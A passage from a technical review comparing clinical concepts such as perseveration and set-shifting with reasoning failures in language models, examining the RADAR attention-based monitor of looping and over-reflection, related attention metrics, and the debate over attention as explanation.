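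Later models made far fewer avoidable errors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) measured how often models returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded and how often they made an error after three correct sorts in a row, each as a share of the opportunities to do so. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were at or near zero on both measures, even with pictures and a fourth possible rule, so card sorting can no longer distinguish the best models.

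Weaker models still differed, and two related ones at first seem to show opposite failures:

| | Returns to excluded rules | Errors after learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5V, text, four rules | 68% | 0% |
| GLM 4.6V, text, four rules | 21% | 43% |
| GLM 4.5V, pictures, three rules | 31% | 40% |
| GLM 4.6V, pictures, three rules | 44% | 9% |

With text, GLM 4.5V looks perseverative and GLM 4.6V looks prone to set loss. The contrast reverses with pictures and fewer rules, so these patterns don't describe lasting traits of the two models. They may not be reliable even within one condition, since each average comes from three runs and the 43% figure has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

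The two rates also overlap, because if a model has learned to sort by colour and goes back to an excluded rule, the error counts in both. The instructions also included a hint, absent from the standard card test, that a wrong answer meant either a mistake or a change of rule. Haznitrama and colleagues caution that a test validated on people needs new validation before anyone uses it to measure the same abilities in models.

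### Tools that stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, moved the test to a practical setting and to newer models. An agent schedules meetings with three groups of tools that do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The working group changes without notice, and a call to any other group returns a failure. Ye copied each session at the point of change, so that one copy went through the change while another carried on as before. These are the results when the working group changed to one that had never worked before:

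| Model | Calls to the working group, no change | Calls to the working group, after a change | Turns that missed it, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 34% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 57% |

After the change, GPT-5.5 made a smaller share of its calls to the working group than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but it missed that group much less often. It usually called the working tools and the others in the same turn. This would look scattered on a monitor that tracked only the share of correct calls. But a turn could still count as complete with the extra calls, so hedging this way was reasonable.

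Ye counts a return to the group that used to work as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group before the change. Otherwise, the agent may still have been exploring.

Adding an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked, and to switch groups after a failure, affected the models very differently. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro no longer missed the new working group after a change. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still missed it in 52% of turns, and MiMo-V2.5 missed it more often than without the instruction.

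## Classifying reasoning states from attention weights

In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang and colleagues present RADAR, a monitor that uses a model's attention weights rather than its text. While the model writes, RADAR estimates which of four states the trace will end up in, and it can then alter the model's attention to prevent a loop.

### Four states and their labels

RADAR learns from finished, labeled traces. To label them, Zhang and colleagues first applied a set of rules, then had a language model check the results and people review them. The rules rely on counting reflection episodes, which are unbroken stretches in which the model verifies, revises, challenges or restarts an earlier conclusion. Several sentences with the same goal count as one episode.

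| State | Reflection episodes | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | Reaches a definite answer |
| Effective reflection | 1 to 5 | Makes progress and reaches a definite answer |
| Excessive reflection | More than 5 | Continues after a complete candidate answer, adds little, and has no verbatim loop |
| Persistent looping | Any number | Hits the length limit with a repetition score of at least 2 |

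Progress means a correction, a changed conclusion, a new constraint or new evidence. Saying again that a sum is right doesn't count.

The repetition score compares a trace with normal ones. For runs of two, three and four tokens, let $r_n$ be the share of all runs of length $n$ that the most frequent run accounts for. The score is

$$\rho = \max_{n \in \{2,3,4\}} \frac{r_n}{\bar r_n}$$

where $\bar r_n$ is the average of $r_n$ over normal traces. If the commonest three-token run makes up 4% of a trace's runs, compared with 0.5% normally, the score is at least 8. A score of 2 is much easier to reach, but the trace must also use up its whole budget of about 16,000 tokens.

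The label doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Each partial trace gets the label of the complete trace, so RADAR learns to forecast the complete trace's label. A classification of persistent looping after 300 tokens therefore means that the trace will probably loop, even if it hasn't started to.

### Prompt Attention Share and Cross-context Token Similarity

RADAR uses two measures, both based on how the current token distributes its attention over everything before it. Prompt Attention Share (PAS) is the fraction that goes to the prompt, averaged over the model's layers:

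$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{p} A^{(l)}_{s,j}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $p$ is the number of prompt tokens, $s$ is the current position, and $A^{(l)}_{s,j}$ is the attention weight that layer $l$ gives to position $j$.

Cross-context Token Similarity (CTS) measures whether the model favours the same tokens in the prompt as in its own text:

$$\text{CTS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|q_P^{(l)}(v)-q_G^{(l)}(v)\right|\right]$$

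For each token $v$, $q_P(v)$ is its share of the attention that goes to the prompt, and $q_G(v)$ is its share of the attention that goes to the generated text. If a token appears several times, its weights are added.

Suppose a model with one layer gets the prompt "Add 5 and 8". It might begin correctly with "5 + 8" or make a slip and write "5 + 5". These are invented attention weights for the two cases:

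| Output | Add | 5 | and | 8 | 5 | + | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The four prompt tokens receive 0.40 of the attention in total, so PAS is 0.40 in both cases. Within the prompt, "5" has a share of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 and "8" has 0.50. In the output "5 + 8", their shares are 0.30 and 0.50, close to those in the prompt. In "5 + 5", the two 5s together have a share of 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

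The value of CTS depends on which tokens the sum includes. Zhang and colleagues' formula covers only tokens that occur in both the prompt and the output, but they write that a token missing from either one gets a share of zero there, which would matter only if the sum covered every token. Their formula for PAS has a different problem, because it sums over positions $p$ to $s$, which are the last prompt token and everything the model has written.

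| Output | PAS as described | PAS as printed | CTS, shared tokens | CTS, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.25 |

When CTS uses only shared tokens, an output that had no token in common with the prompt would get a perfect score of 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it never happened in their traces.

The paper also interprets PAS inconsistently in its results, treating high PAS as attention to the generated text in direct answering but as attention to the prompt in excessive reflection. The plotted PAS must be the prompt's share of attention, at least for the model GLM-4.7-Flash. One figure divides PAS by the value it would have if attention were spread evenly, and for that model's looping traces this ratio reaches 44.25 after 4,000 generated tokens. If PAS were the generated text's share, a ratio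 that high would need a prompt of about 173,000 tokens. If it is the prompt's share, any prompt of up to 92 tokens could produce it.

### Three features and a small classifier

After $k$ generated tokens, RADAR summarises the trace so far in three numbers:

- the slope of a straight line fitted to the PAS values, which shows whether attention is moving towards the prompt or away from it
- the level of CTS
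- the logarithm of $k$

Zhang and colleagues describe the second feature as an average, but their formula takes the maximum. If CTS starts at 0.8 and then drops to 0.2 for two measurements, the average is 0.4 but the maximum is still 0.8. The maximum can never fall as measurements are added, so it would hide a trace that began normally and went wrong later. They also write a maximum for what they describe as the average PAS of each layer, so both may be notation errors.

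The classifier puts the three features on a common scale and converts them into a probability for each state:

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{\,\mathbf{w}_c\cdot \mathbf{z}+b_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,\mathbf{w}_{c'}\cdot \mathbf{z}+b_{c'}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ holds the three features, and each state $c$ has three weights $\mathbf{w}_c$ and a constant $b_c$. The classifier has only 16 learned parameters, so it takes almost no compute to run.

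During generation, RADAR records PAS and CTS every 32 tokens but classifies the trace only when the total length reaches 256 tokens and each time it doubles after that. If a trace starts to go wrong at 1,100 tokens, RADAR doesn't classify it again until 2,048.

### Accuracy and early warning

Zhang and colleagues tested RADAR on five open-weight models, with about 25 traces from each of nine sources. Five sources contained ordinary questions on subjects from grade-school arithmetic to econometrics. The other four, Recur, LoopLLM, Joint and MiP, contained inputs that provoke overlong reasoning. RADAR learned each state from a different source: direct answering from arithmetic, effective reflection from graduate-level science, excessive reflection from Recur and persistent looping from LoopLLM.

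Average accuracy was 89.8%, ranging from 84.3% for QwQ-32B to 93.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash. RADAR classified nearly every trace correctly on most of the ordinary questions, but only 48% to 68% on econometrics.

The accuracy reported for GLM-4.7-Flash seems too high. The test was supposed to count a trace as one of the two normal states if the input did not provoke a loop. None of the Recur inputs made this model loop, and RADAR classified all of those traces as excessive reflection. These classifications should count as errors, but the results table lists them as 100% correct. Counting them as errors would lower the model's accuracy to 82.7% and the overall average to about 87.5%.

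These errors may come more from the test's labels than from RADAR. In one of the traces, GLM-4.7-Flash correctly calculated that a bag of sweets weighed 2,600 grams, then kept raising the possibility that the user had miscopied a number. Zhang and colleagues describe this as over-reflection. The test counted it as normal only because the model eventually stopped, although their definition of excessive reflection doesn't require a loop.

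CTS separated the states clearly on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but less well on GLM-4.7-Flash:

| Mean CTS | Direct answering | Effective reflection | Excessive reflection | Persistent looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.87 | 0.81 | Low | 0.75 |

Excessive reflection had a lower mean CTS than either normal state in all five models. In these traces, the model attended to different words in its own text than in the prompt. Results for looping were less consistent across models, and on GLM-4.7-Flash its CTS was close to normal.

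To measure early warning, Zhang and colleagues added the probabilities of the two harmful states and recorded when the total first passed various thresholds. These are the average positions, in generated tokens:

| Inputs | Repetition begins | Passes 50% | Passes 70% | Passes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 994 | 75 | 267 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 1,269 | 2,461 |
| MiP | 4,447 | 450 | 735 | 1,599 |

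This comparison excludes Joint because it manipulates the output process directly. At 50%, the warning came hundreds or thousands of tokens before the loop, but at 90% it came too late for two of the three sets.

The table covers only traces that later looped, so it doesn't show how often a normal trace would pass the same threshold. In another test, a 50% threshold applied at the last checkpoint of each trace separated harmful from normal traces with an average accuracy of 85%, and a 90% threshold did so with 88%. Waiting for the higher threshold therefore added little accuracy and took much longer.

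### Changing the weights

If RADAR gives either harmful state a probability above 50%, it changes the model's attention, starting with the next token and continuing until the reasoning ends. Zhang and colleagues call this attention realignment. It applies only to layers that had high PAS in the training data and currently have a CTS below 0.5.

In each of these layers, RADAR first rescales the attention weights so that the prompt gets about the share it had in normal traces of similar length. It then finds tokens that occur in both the prompt and the output but get a larger share of attention in the output. It cuts that share to match their share in the prompt and divides the difference among the other generated tokens.

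In the "5 + 5" example, the 5s receive 80% of the attention within the output but 25% within the prompt. If the prompt's total share stayed at 0.40, realignment would cut the combined weight of the two generated 5s from 0.48 to 0.15 and raise the weight of "+" from 0.12 to 0.45. But realignment might not act at all, because the layer qualifies if CTS covers all tokens (0.25) but not if it covers only shared ones (0.725).

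| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.0% | 40.0% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40.8% | 24.8% | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.4% | 18.4% | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.8% | 26.4% | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.8% | 26.4% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Average | 37.0% | 27.2% | 67.5% | 71.5% |

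The loop rates come from inputs that provoke overlong reasoning, while the accuracy figures come from ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues give the starting loop rate as 36.8% in their conclusion, but the five rates average 37.0%.

Realignment reduced loops in every model without much harm to ordinary answers, though most of the loops remained. A cruder method, forbidding the model to repeat any run of three tokens, cut the loop rate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 56% to zero but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 66.4% to 58.4%.

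### Averages and individual heads

PAS resembles an earlier measure, the lookback ratio, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. The lookback ratio corrects for length by comparing the average attention per prompt token, $a_P$, with the average per generated token, $a_G$:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{a_P}{a_P + a_G}$$

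In the "5 + 5" example, $a_P$ is 0.10 and $a_G$ is 0.20, so the ratio is 0.33. The correction matters more in long traces. If a model spread its attention evenly after a 100-token prompt, PAS would fall from 0.50 after 100 generated tokens to 0.10 after 900, only because there was more text to attend to, while the lookback ratio would stay at 0.50.

Chuang and colleagues also kept a separate ratio for each of their model's 1,024 attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within each layer. A classifier trained on question answering detected unsupported statements in summaries with an AUC of 0.85 when it was given the start and end of each statement. With fixed windows of eight tokens, as a live monitor might use, the AUC was 0.66.

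A detector that relies on individual heads is hard to move to another model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios for the same unsupported token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The ratios at matching positions were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04), so a head that gave a strong signal in one model could give none in the other. Their monitor treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable, and it outperformed the alternatives on models it had not been trained on. RADAR avoids the problem by averaging across heads, but this may obscure the signal from a few heads that matter.

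### Clinical terms for the four states

Two of RADAR's states resemble perseveration, and none of them describes scattered reasoning.

| RADAR state | Closest clinical term | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | None | May contain either kind of failure |
| Effective reflection | None | May contain either kind of failure |
| Excessive reflection | Perseveration | The model may be doubting a correct answer |
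| Persistent looping | Perseveration, continuous or recurrent | The repeated text need not have failed |

Persistent looping is the verbatim loop described earlier. Excessive reflection is closer to circling in new words, and also closer to the clinical definition, because a model that already has a complete answer has a reason to stop. But unlike a patient who keeps sorting by colour and can't give up a wrong rule, the model that weighed the sweets can't settle on a right answer.

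RADAR's rules for its four states would probably class both failures in the theatre problem as normal. In the equal-split trace, the model redoes the division, checks the takings and goes back to its equation, which makes about three reflection episodes before a definite answer. That count qualifies as effective reflection, although a reviewer might object that the model made no progress. In the seating trace, the model turns to the rows without checking or revising anything, so there are no episodes, or one if the change of method counts as a restart. Classing both as normal is reasonable for a monitor meant to stop runaway output, since both traces are short.

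The rules could classify a longer scattered trace as a harmful state, but under a misleading name. Restarts count as reflection episodes, so a model that keeps switching between sound methods could easily exceed five. If it had also written down a complete answer along the way, the rules would group it with models that keep returning to the same doubt.

### Attention to distracting material

PAS is too coarse to detect when an irrelevant detail in the question, such as the theatre's 10 rows, captures the model's attention, because attention to any part of the prompt raises PAS equally. Other researchers have measured attention to particular words instead.

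*Lost in the Noise* tested a small Qwen reasoning model on Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting questions, which include irrelevant probabilities. Strong attention to the irrelevant material was far more common when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. *SWEET* (2026) compared positions within single traces, focusing on those where the model's hidden states suggested it was taking up an irrelevant clause. In five models, these positions gave the clause 1.6 to 3.5 times as much attention as other positions at a similar depth in the trace. The effect was specific to the clause, since attention to the rest of the problem hardly differed.

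These comparisons don't show that the extra attention causes the errors, since a model may also look closely at a detail in order to dismiss it. *Back to the Question* (2026) provides causal evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images. The researchers added irrelevant images that made some answers wrong. Blocking attention from the question's words to those images in the middle layers corrected such answers, while blocking direct attention from the answer position to the images recovered only 3%. The distraction therefore mostly reached the answer indirectly, through the question's words. PAS and CTS look only at the current token's attention, so they could miss this indirect influence. Distraction may or may not take the same route in text-only reasoning.

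In all three studies, the researchers knew which material was irrelevant because they had inserted it, but a monitor would have to identify irrelevant material without that knowledge.

Models can also attend too much to relevant material. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems a model had solved and added constraints that its solution already met, such as using a certain keyword. Models often failed the same problems once the constraints were added.

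Qi and colleagues calculated their Constraint Attention Score separately for each head in the last four layers, then averaged the results. For each head, they took the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of its attention, found the fraction of that set belonging to the constraints, and divided that fraction by the constraints' share of the whole context. If constraints make up 10% of the context but 30% of the set, the score is 3.

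On mathematics problems, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning. But difficulty with a problem could also cause a model to attend more to its instructions. Either way, this isn't distractibility in the clinical sense, because the constraints are part of the task.

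### Dispersed attention

Scattered reasoning might come with scattered attention weights. Attention entropy, the usual measure of this scatter, applies the entropy formula to attention weights instead of next-token probabilities. For the "5 + 5" weights it is 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven tokens. The maximum grows with the length of the text, reaching 6.91 for 1,000 tokens, so attention entropy tends to rise as a trace gets longer.

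Attention entropy also rises with difficulty. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) found higher entropy in Mistral-7B on harder versions of a task. Adding reasoning steps lowered it, from 5.04 to 4.94 at one level of difficulty, even though the text became longer. A high value may therefore mean only that the problem is hard.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that accuracy on its puzzles fell as attention entropy rose, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74 in five open-weight models. But longer puzzles lower accuracy and raise entropy, which could produce much of the correlation.

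More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to predict wrong answers to mathematics problems in two small Qwen models. Their main measure is how much attention entropy varies from layer to layer. They call it temporal, although it compares layers at a single step. These are the AUCs for a classifier using features of the attention weights and for one using next-token probabilities:

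| Problems and model size | Next-token probabilities | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Competition, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Competition, 3 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Attention did somewhat better each time, but 0.66 is still a weak signal. In the classifier, a high maximum attention entropy predicted failure, while a high average counted towards success. The two are probably correlated, so their separate effects are hard to interpret, but the result doesn't support a simple rule that dispersed attention is bad.

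Halo, a monitor from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, nevertheless relies on such a rule. At each step it computes a drift score from the attention entropy $H_t$, averaged over all heads and layers, and adds it to a running total:

$$\Omega_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (\beta + \alpha H_k)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from calibration. When the total reaches a threshold, Halo has the model summarise its work, discards the original reasoning and starts again from the question and the summary. Entropy is never negative, so the total can only grow unless $\beta$ is negative. If the total can only grow, Halo would interrupt any trace that went on long enough, even if the reasoning was sound.

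On a set of olympiad-level problems, Halo raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate from 12.5% to 42.7%. CoT-Valve, which trains models to write shorter reasoning and doesn't monitor attention, reached 40.2%, so most of the gain was possible without attention entropy. The absolute figures are also puzzling, because Li and colleagues elsewhere report 76.8% without Halo on the same benchmark for a closely related Llama model of the same size.

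## Whether the attention-based categories are valid

The case for diagnosing reasoning failures from attention weights has four steps:

1. In people, clinging to a failed rule and losing a working rule are distinct errors.
2. Reasoning models make the same two errors.
3. Attention weights show which of the two errors a model is making.
4. A monitor can therefore read the type of failure from attention weights.

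The claim about people is mostly sound as a description of behaviour. The two error rates can vary separately, although one person may have high rates of both. Either error can have several causes. Barack and Platt raise a deeper doubt by suggesting that people search for a rule much as animals forage, staying while rewards are good and exploring when they fall. If so, perseverative, efficient and random errors could all come from one search process that tracks rewards with varying accuracy.

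The claim about models holds only loosely. Models do return to steps they have refuted and abandon sound ones, but researchers have seldom checked whether the model had a reason to stop or to continue. Some traces are also hard to classify. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two AIME problems on which a model found the correct solution, drifted to other approaches and ran out of tokens before answering. Leaving a correct solution is a scattered failure, but RADAR's rules could class such traces as excessive reflection.

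The claim that attention weights can separate scattered from perseverative reasoning is the weakest, because nobody has tested it directly. RADAR does try to detect failures from attention, but none of its four states is a scattered failure, so even perfect accuracy would not show that the claim is true. Its states are still interpreted in the same way as a clinical score, so they should be checked against the same five criteria: whether they differ between the right groups, agree with other measures of the same thing, are distinct from measures of other things, are reliable, and predict something useful.

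### Reasoning states or types of prompt

RADAR's four states differ in the expected way on its training traces, but Zhang and colleagues took the traces for each state from a different source, so the prompts differed too. A classifier that recognised only the kind of prompt could have learned all four labels.

RADAR doesn't take the prompt's words as input, but its CTS feature depends on which tokens the prompt contains, and the slope of PAS depends on the prompt's length. If a model spread its attention evenly, the share on a 50-token prompt would fall from 1 to 0.33 after 100 generated tokens, while the share on a 400-token prompt would fall only to 0.80. The first slope would be more than three times as steep because of prompt length alone. Zhang and colleagues correct PAS for length in their plots, but the classifier uses the uncorrected values.

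Results on new sources partly answer this objection. RADAR correctly classified at least 96% of geography questions and all world history questions, although it had trained on neither, so it hadn't simply memorised its training sources. It might still rely on a general cue such as prompt length. On econometrics, its accuracy was 48% to 68%, so either the classifier or the test labels must be unreliable there. Zhang and colleagues chose that source to represent effective reflection, but if some of the answers contained no reflection, classifying them as direct may have been correct.

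Attacks that fail to make a model loop provide a better test. RADAR gave the expected normal labels to these shares of them:

| Model | Recur | LoopLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No failed attacks | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18% | 85% |
| QwQ-32B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0% in the text, 100% in the results table | No failed attacks |

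The Recur results look like prompt recognition. On GLM and the three models between it and Llama-8B, RADAR's most probable state for failed attacks was, on average, excessive reflection.

LoopLLM gives RADAR some support. On Qwen-14B, RADAR classified 80% of the successful attacks as looping and 85% of the failed ones as normal, even though all came from the same source. With about 25 traces, those percentages probably mean 4 of 5 and 17 of 20. Chance would produce that split only about 1% of the time. However, a trace counts as looping only if it reaches the length limit, and length is one of RADAR's three features. If RADAR classified these traces at their end, length alone could have separated them.

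Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for the Recur results on GLM, arguing that RADAR detected an internal signature of excessive reflection that never developed into a visible loop. This is plausible for traces like the one about the bag of sweets. But the training and test inputs came from the same attack, so the signature could reflect the prompts rather than excessive reflection.

Reviewers could decide between the two explanations by relabelling the failed Recur traces without seeing RADAR's output. If RADAR gave higher scores to the traces with excessive reflection than to those without it, the type of prompt could not explain the difference. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing right and wrong traces of the same problem. It reports strong error detection using the outputs of attention heads rather than their weights, but it doesn't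 distinguish kinds of error.

### Alarms that come before the reflection

On Recur inputs, the combined probability of the two harmful states passed 50% after an average of 75 generated tokens, or about three sentences. More than five reflection episodes can hardly fit into three sentences. RADAR also records attention only every 32 tokens, so by then it would have had only two or three measurements for fitting the slope of PAS.

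Zhang and colleagues reply that RADAR estimates the risk of later trouble. This is consistent with how they trained the classifier, and an early warning is useful to an operator. But RADAR could make accurate forecasts by detecting dangerous prompts. A classifier that reads the prompt's text might do the same before the model writes anything, and Zhang and colleagues don't compare RADAR with one.

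Output length alone can't explain RADAR's early alarms. Normal traces averaged between 1,184 and 2,120 tokens, depending on the model, while the 50% alarms came after an average of 61 to 997 tokens, depending on the attack. Length could still explain much of the accuracy on complete traces. The paper's ablation tests change the thresholds and the number of layers but never remove a feature, so how much PAS, CTS and length each contribute is unknown.

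Inputs with a missing premise (MiP) are the most favourable case. RADAR was trained to detect looping on a different attack, yet its looping score passed 50% about 4,000 tokens before the repetition began. Even here, the rate of early false alarms is unknown.

### Agreement with other measures

Zhang and colleagues don't run RADAR alongside another detector on the same traces, so how well it agrees with other methods is unknown. But the studies of verbatim loops describe similar attention patterns. Duan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B concentrates its attention on the first few tokens and the most recent 128, and a loop soon fills those 128 with repetitions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that some attention heads lock onto the repeated end of the text. Zhang and colleagues report that looping models shift their attention towards recent output.

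GLM-4.7-Flash is an exception. Its CTS during loops was close to normal, and its PAS rose to 44 times the value for evenly spread attention. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its loops are strongly anchored to the prompt. The rise may be misleading, because the prompt's share under evenly spread attention shrinks as the output grows, so the ratio rises even if the prompt's actual share stays constant. If an 86-token prompt always received 93% of the attention, the ratio would be 0.94 after one generated token and 44.2 after 4,000. But a share that high would still be very different from attention locked onto recent output, so "persistent looping" appears to cover different attention patterns in different models.

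Attention patterns also vary between models on a clinical memory task. In the n-back task, the participant compares each item with the one a fixed number of steps earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) looked for heads that attend to that earlier item. The best head in Qwen 2 72B put 72% of its attention on the earlier item, compared with 9% for the best head in Llama 3.1 70B. A monitor calibrated on one model family could therefore be inaccurate on another.

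LoopGuard detects loops by looking for repetitive text and long runs of near-certain tokens, without using attention. It then deletes the repeated passage from the cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. This reduced the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points, so access to the repeated passage evidently helps to sustain a loop. But deleting the passage removes its content as well as the attention to it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the attention weights. The results also suggest that a monitor can catch verbatim loops without using attention.

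### Reliability

Zhang and colleagues don't report how consistent RADAR's classifications are when a model answers the same question several times. Their samples are also small. The 48% accuracy on econometrics probably means 12 of 25 traces, which is compatible with a true rate of about 28% to 69%.

The alarm threshold seems fairly stable across models. A single threshold of 70% for all five models gave an average accuracy of 87.4%, 2.2 points below the average when each model had its own best threshold.

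Their check on the choice of layers is less informative. They report that the layers selected under a strict limit were always among those selected under a looser one, and treat this as evidence of robustness. But they take both sets from the top of the same ranking, so the larger set would contain the smaller one even if the ranking were random.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a more useful check in *Thought Anchors*. They measured how strongly each attention head in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B focused on particular sentences, scoring each half of their problems separately. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, so how strongly some heads focus is fairly stable across problems.

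### What realignment can establish

A diagnosis is useful if it helps someone choose a remedy. RADAR applies the same attention realignment to excessive reflection and persistent looping, so the distinction between them doesn't affect the remedy.

Across the five models, realignment reduced the loop rate most on LoopLLM, the attack from which RADAR had learned to recognize looping. The rate fell from 34.4% to 12.8% on LoopLLM inputs, compared with 60.8% to 52.8% on inputs with a missing premise and 16% to 12% on Recur.

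Realignment also raised accuracy on ordinary questions in four of the five models, including a 10.4-point gain in Qwen3.6-27B. This is surprising because realignment should act only on traces that RADAR classifies as harmful, and RADAR classified nearly all ordinary traces as normal. The accuracy figures are consistent with a set of 125 questions, so that gain would be 13 more correct answers. If realignment caused the gain, it must have acted on at least 13 ordinary traces, and its benefit would not be specific to runaway reasoning.

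The change could also be due to chance. The model samples its tokens partly at random, and two independent runs on 125 questions would differ by this much about 8% of the time even if realignment did nothing. This was also the largest of five changes, and chance is more likely to produce a change this large in five comparisons than in one.

The diagnosis may be unnecessary. A rival method, AUSteer, adjusts selected internal activations without first classifying the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it reduced the loop rate to 37.3%, compared with 40.0% for RADAR, and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. The difference is probably only 2 traces out of 75, but RADAR showed no advantage from classifying the reasoning first.

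A sham treatment would test whether the particular attention pattern that RADAR corrects matters. It would change the same amount of attention in the same number of layers, but redirect it at random. If this reduced loops just as much, the benefit would come from disturbing the model in general.

### Distraction in the prompt and in the trace

The evidence on scattered failure comes from other studies, such as *Lost in the Noise*. RADAR's measures could miss the kind of change they describe. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put a short irrelevant passage before a question and measured where the attention in a selected part of each model went:

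| Model | Change for the irrelevant passage | Change for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.23 | −0.09 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.14 | −0.09 |

The first token is an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. In Llama and Mistral, the irrelevant passage gained about as much attention as the first token lost. Both are part of the prompt, so PAS would barely change.

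PAS may move in a misleading direction if a model repeats irrelevant material in its own reasoning. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models restate textual distractors in the trace and return to them repeatedly. Attention to these restatements counts as attention to generated text, which lowers PAS. Attention to a verbatim loop also lowers PAS, so the same fall could come from either kind of failure.

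The study also found that attention is a poor measure of the number of distractors. Adding one irrelevant visual element raised attention to the image from 0.96% to 2.04%, but adding up to three more hardly changed it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions and has a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

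Neither condition held consistently. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare the weights with how sensitive the output was to each word. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the original weights were higher on the word "waste", but they found other weights that were higher on "was" and gave the same prediction.

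A simpler network that processed each word separately showed better agreement, with a tau of about 0.65 on both sets. This suggests that the poor agreement comes from mixing information between positions before applying attention, since a high weight on one word may then reflect information from its neighbours. Transformers do such mixing at every layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about correlations but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these separately for each text, whereas a trained network produced the original weights. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't refute the first.

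They then tested whether trained weights contain useful information by passing them to a network that saw each word on its own. On the task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, they compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Weights given to the simpler network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.40 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.70 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.75 |
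| Altered to differ from the original but give similar predictions | 0.50 |

The original attention weights helped most, so they were not arbitrary. On two news-sorting tasks, however, equal weights worked almost as well as trained ones in the full network, so attention could explain little there. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that researchers who want to know which words matter should use input saliency methods, which exist for that purpose.

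Much of this dispute doesn't affect RADAR's use for prediction, because attention weights could predict a loop without causing it, just as a barometer can predict rain. The dispute matters when someone uses the weights to explain why a trace is failing, or changes them to fix the failure.

### Newer causal tests

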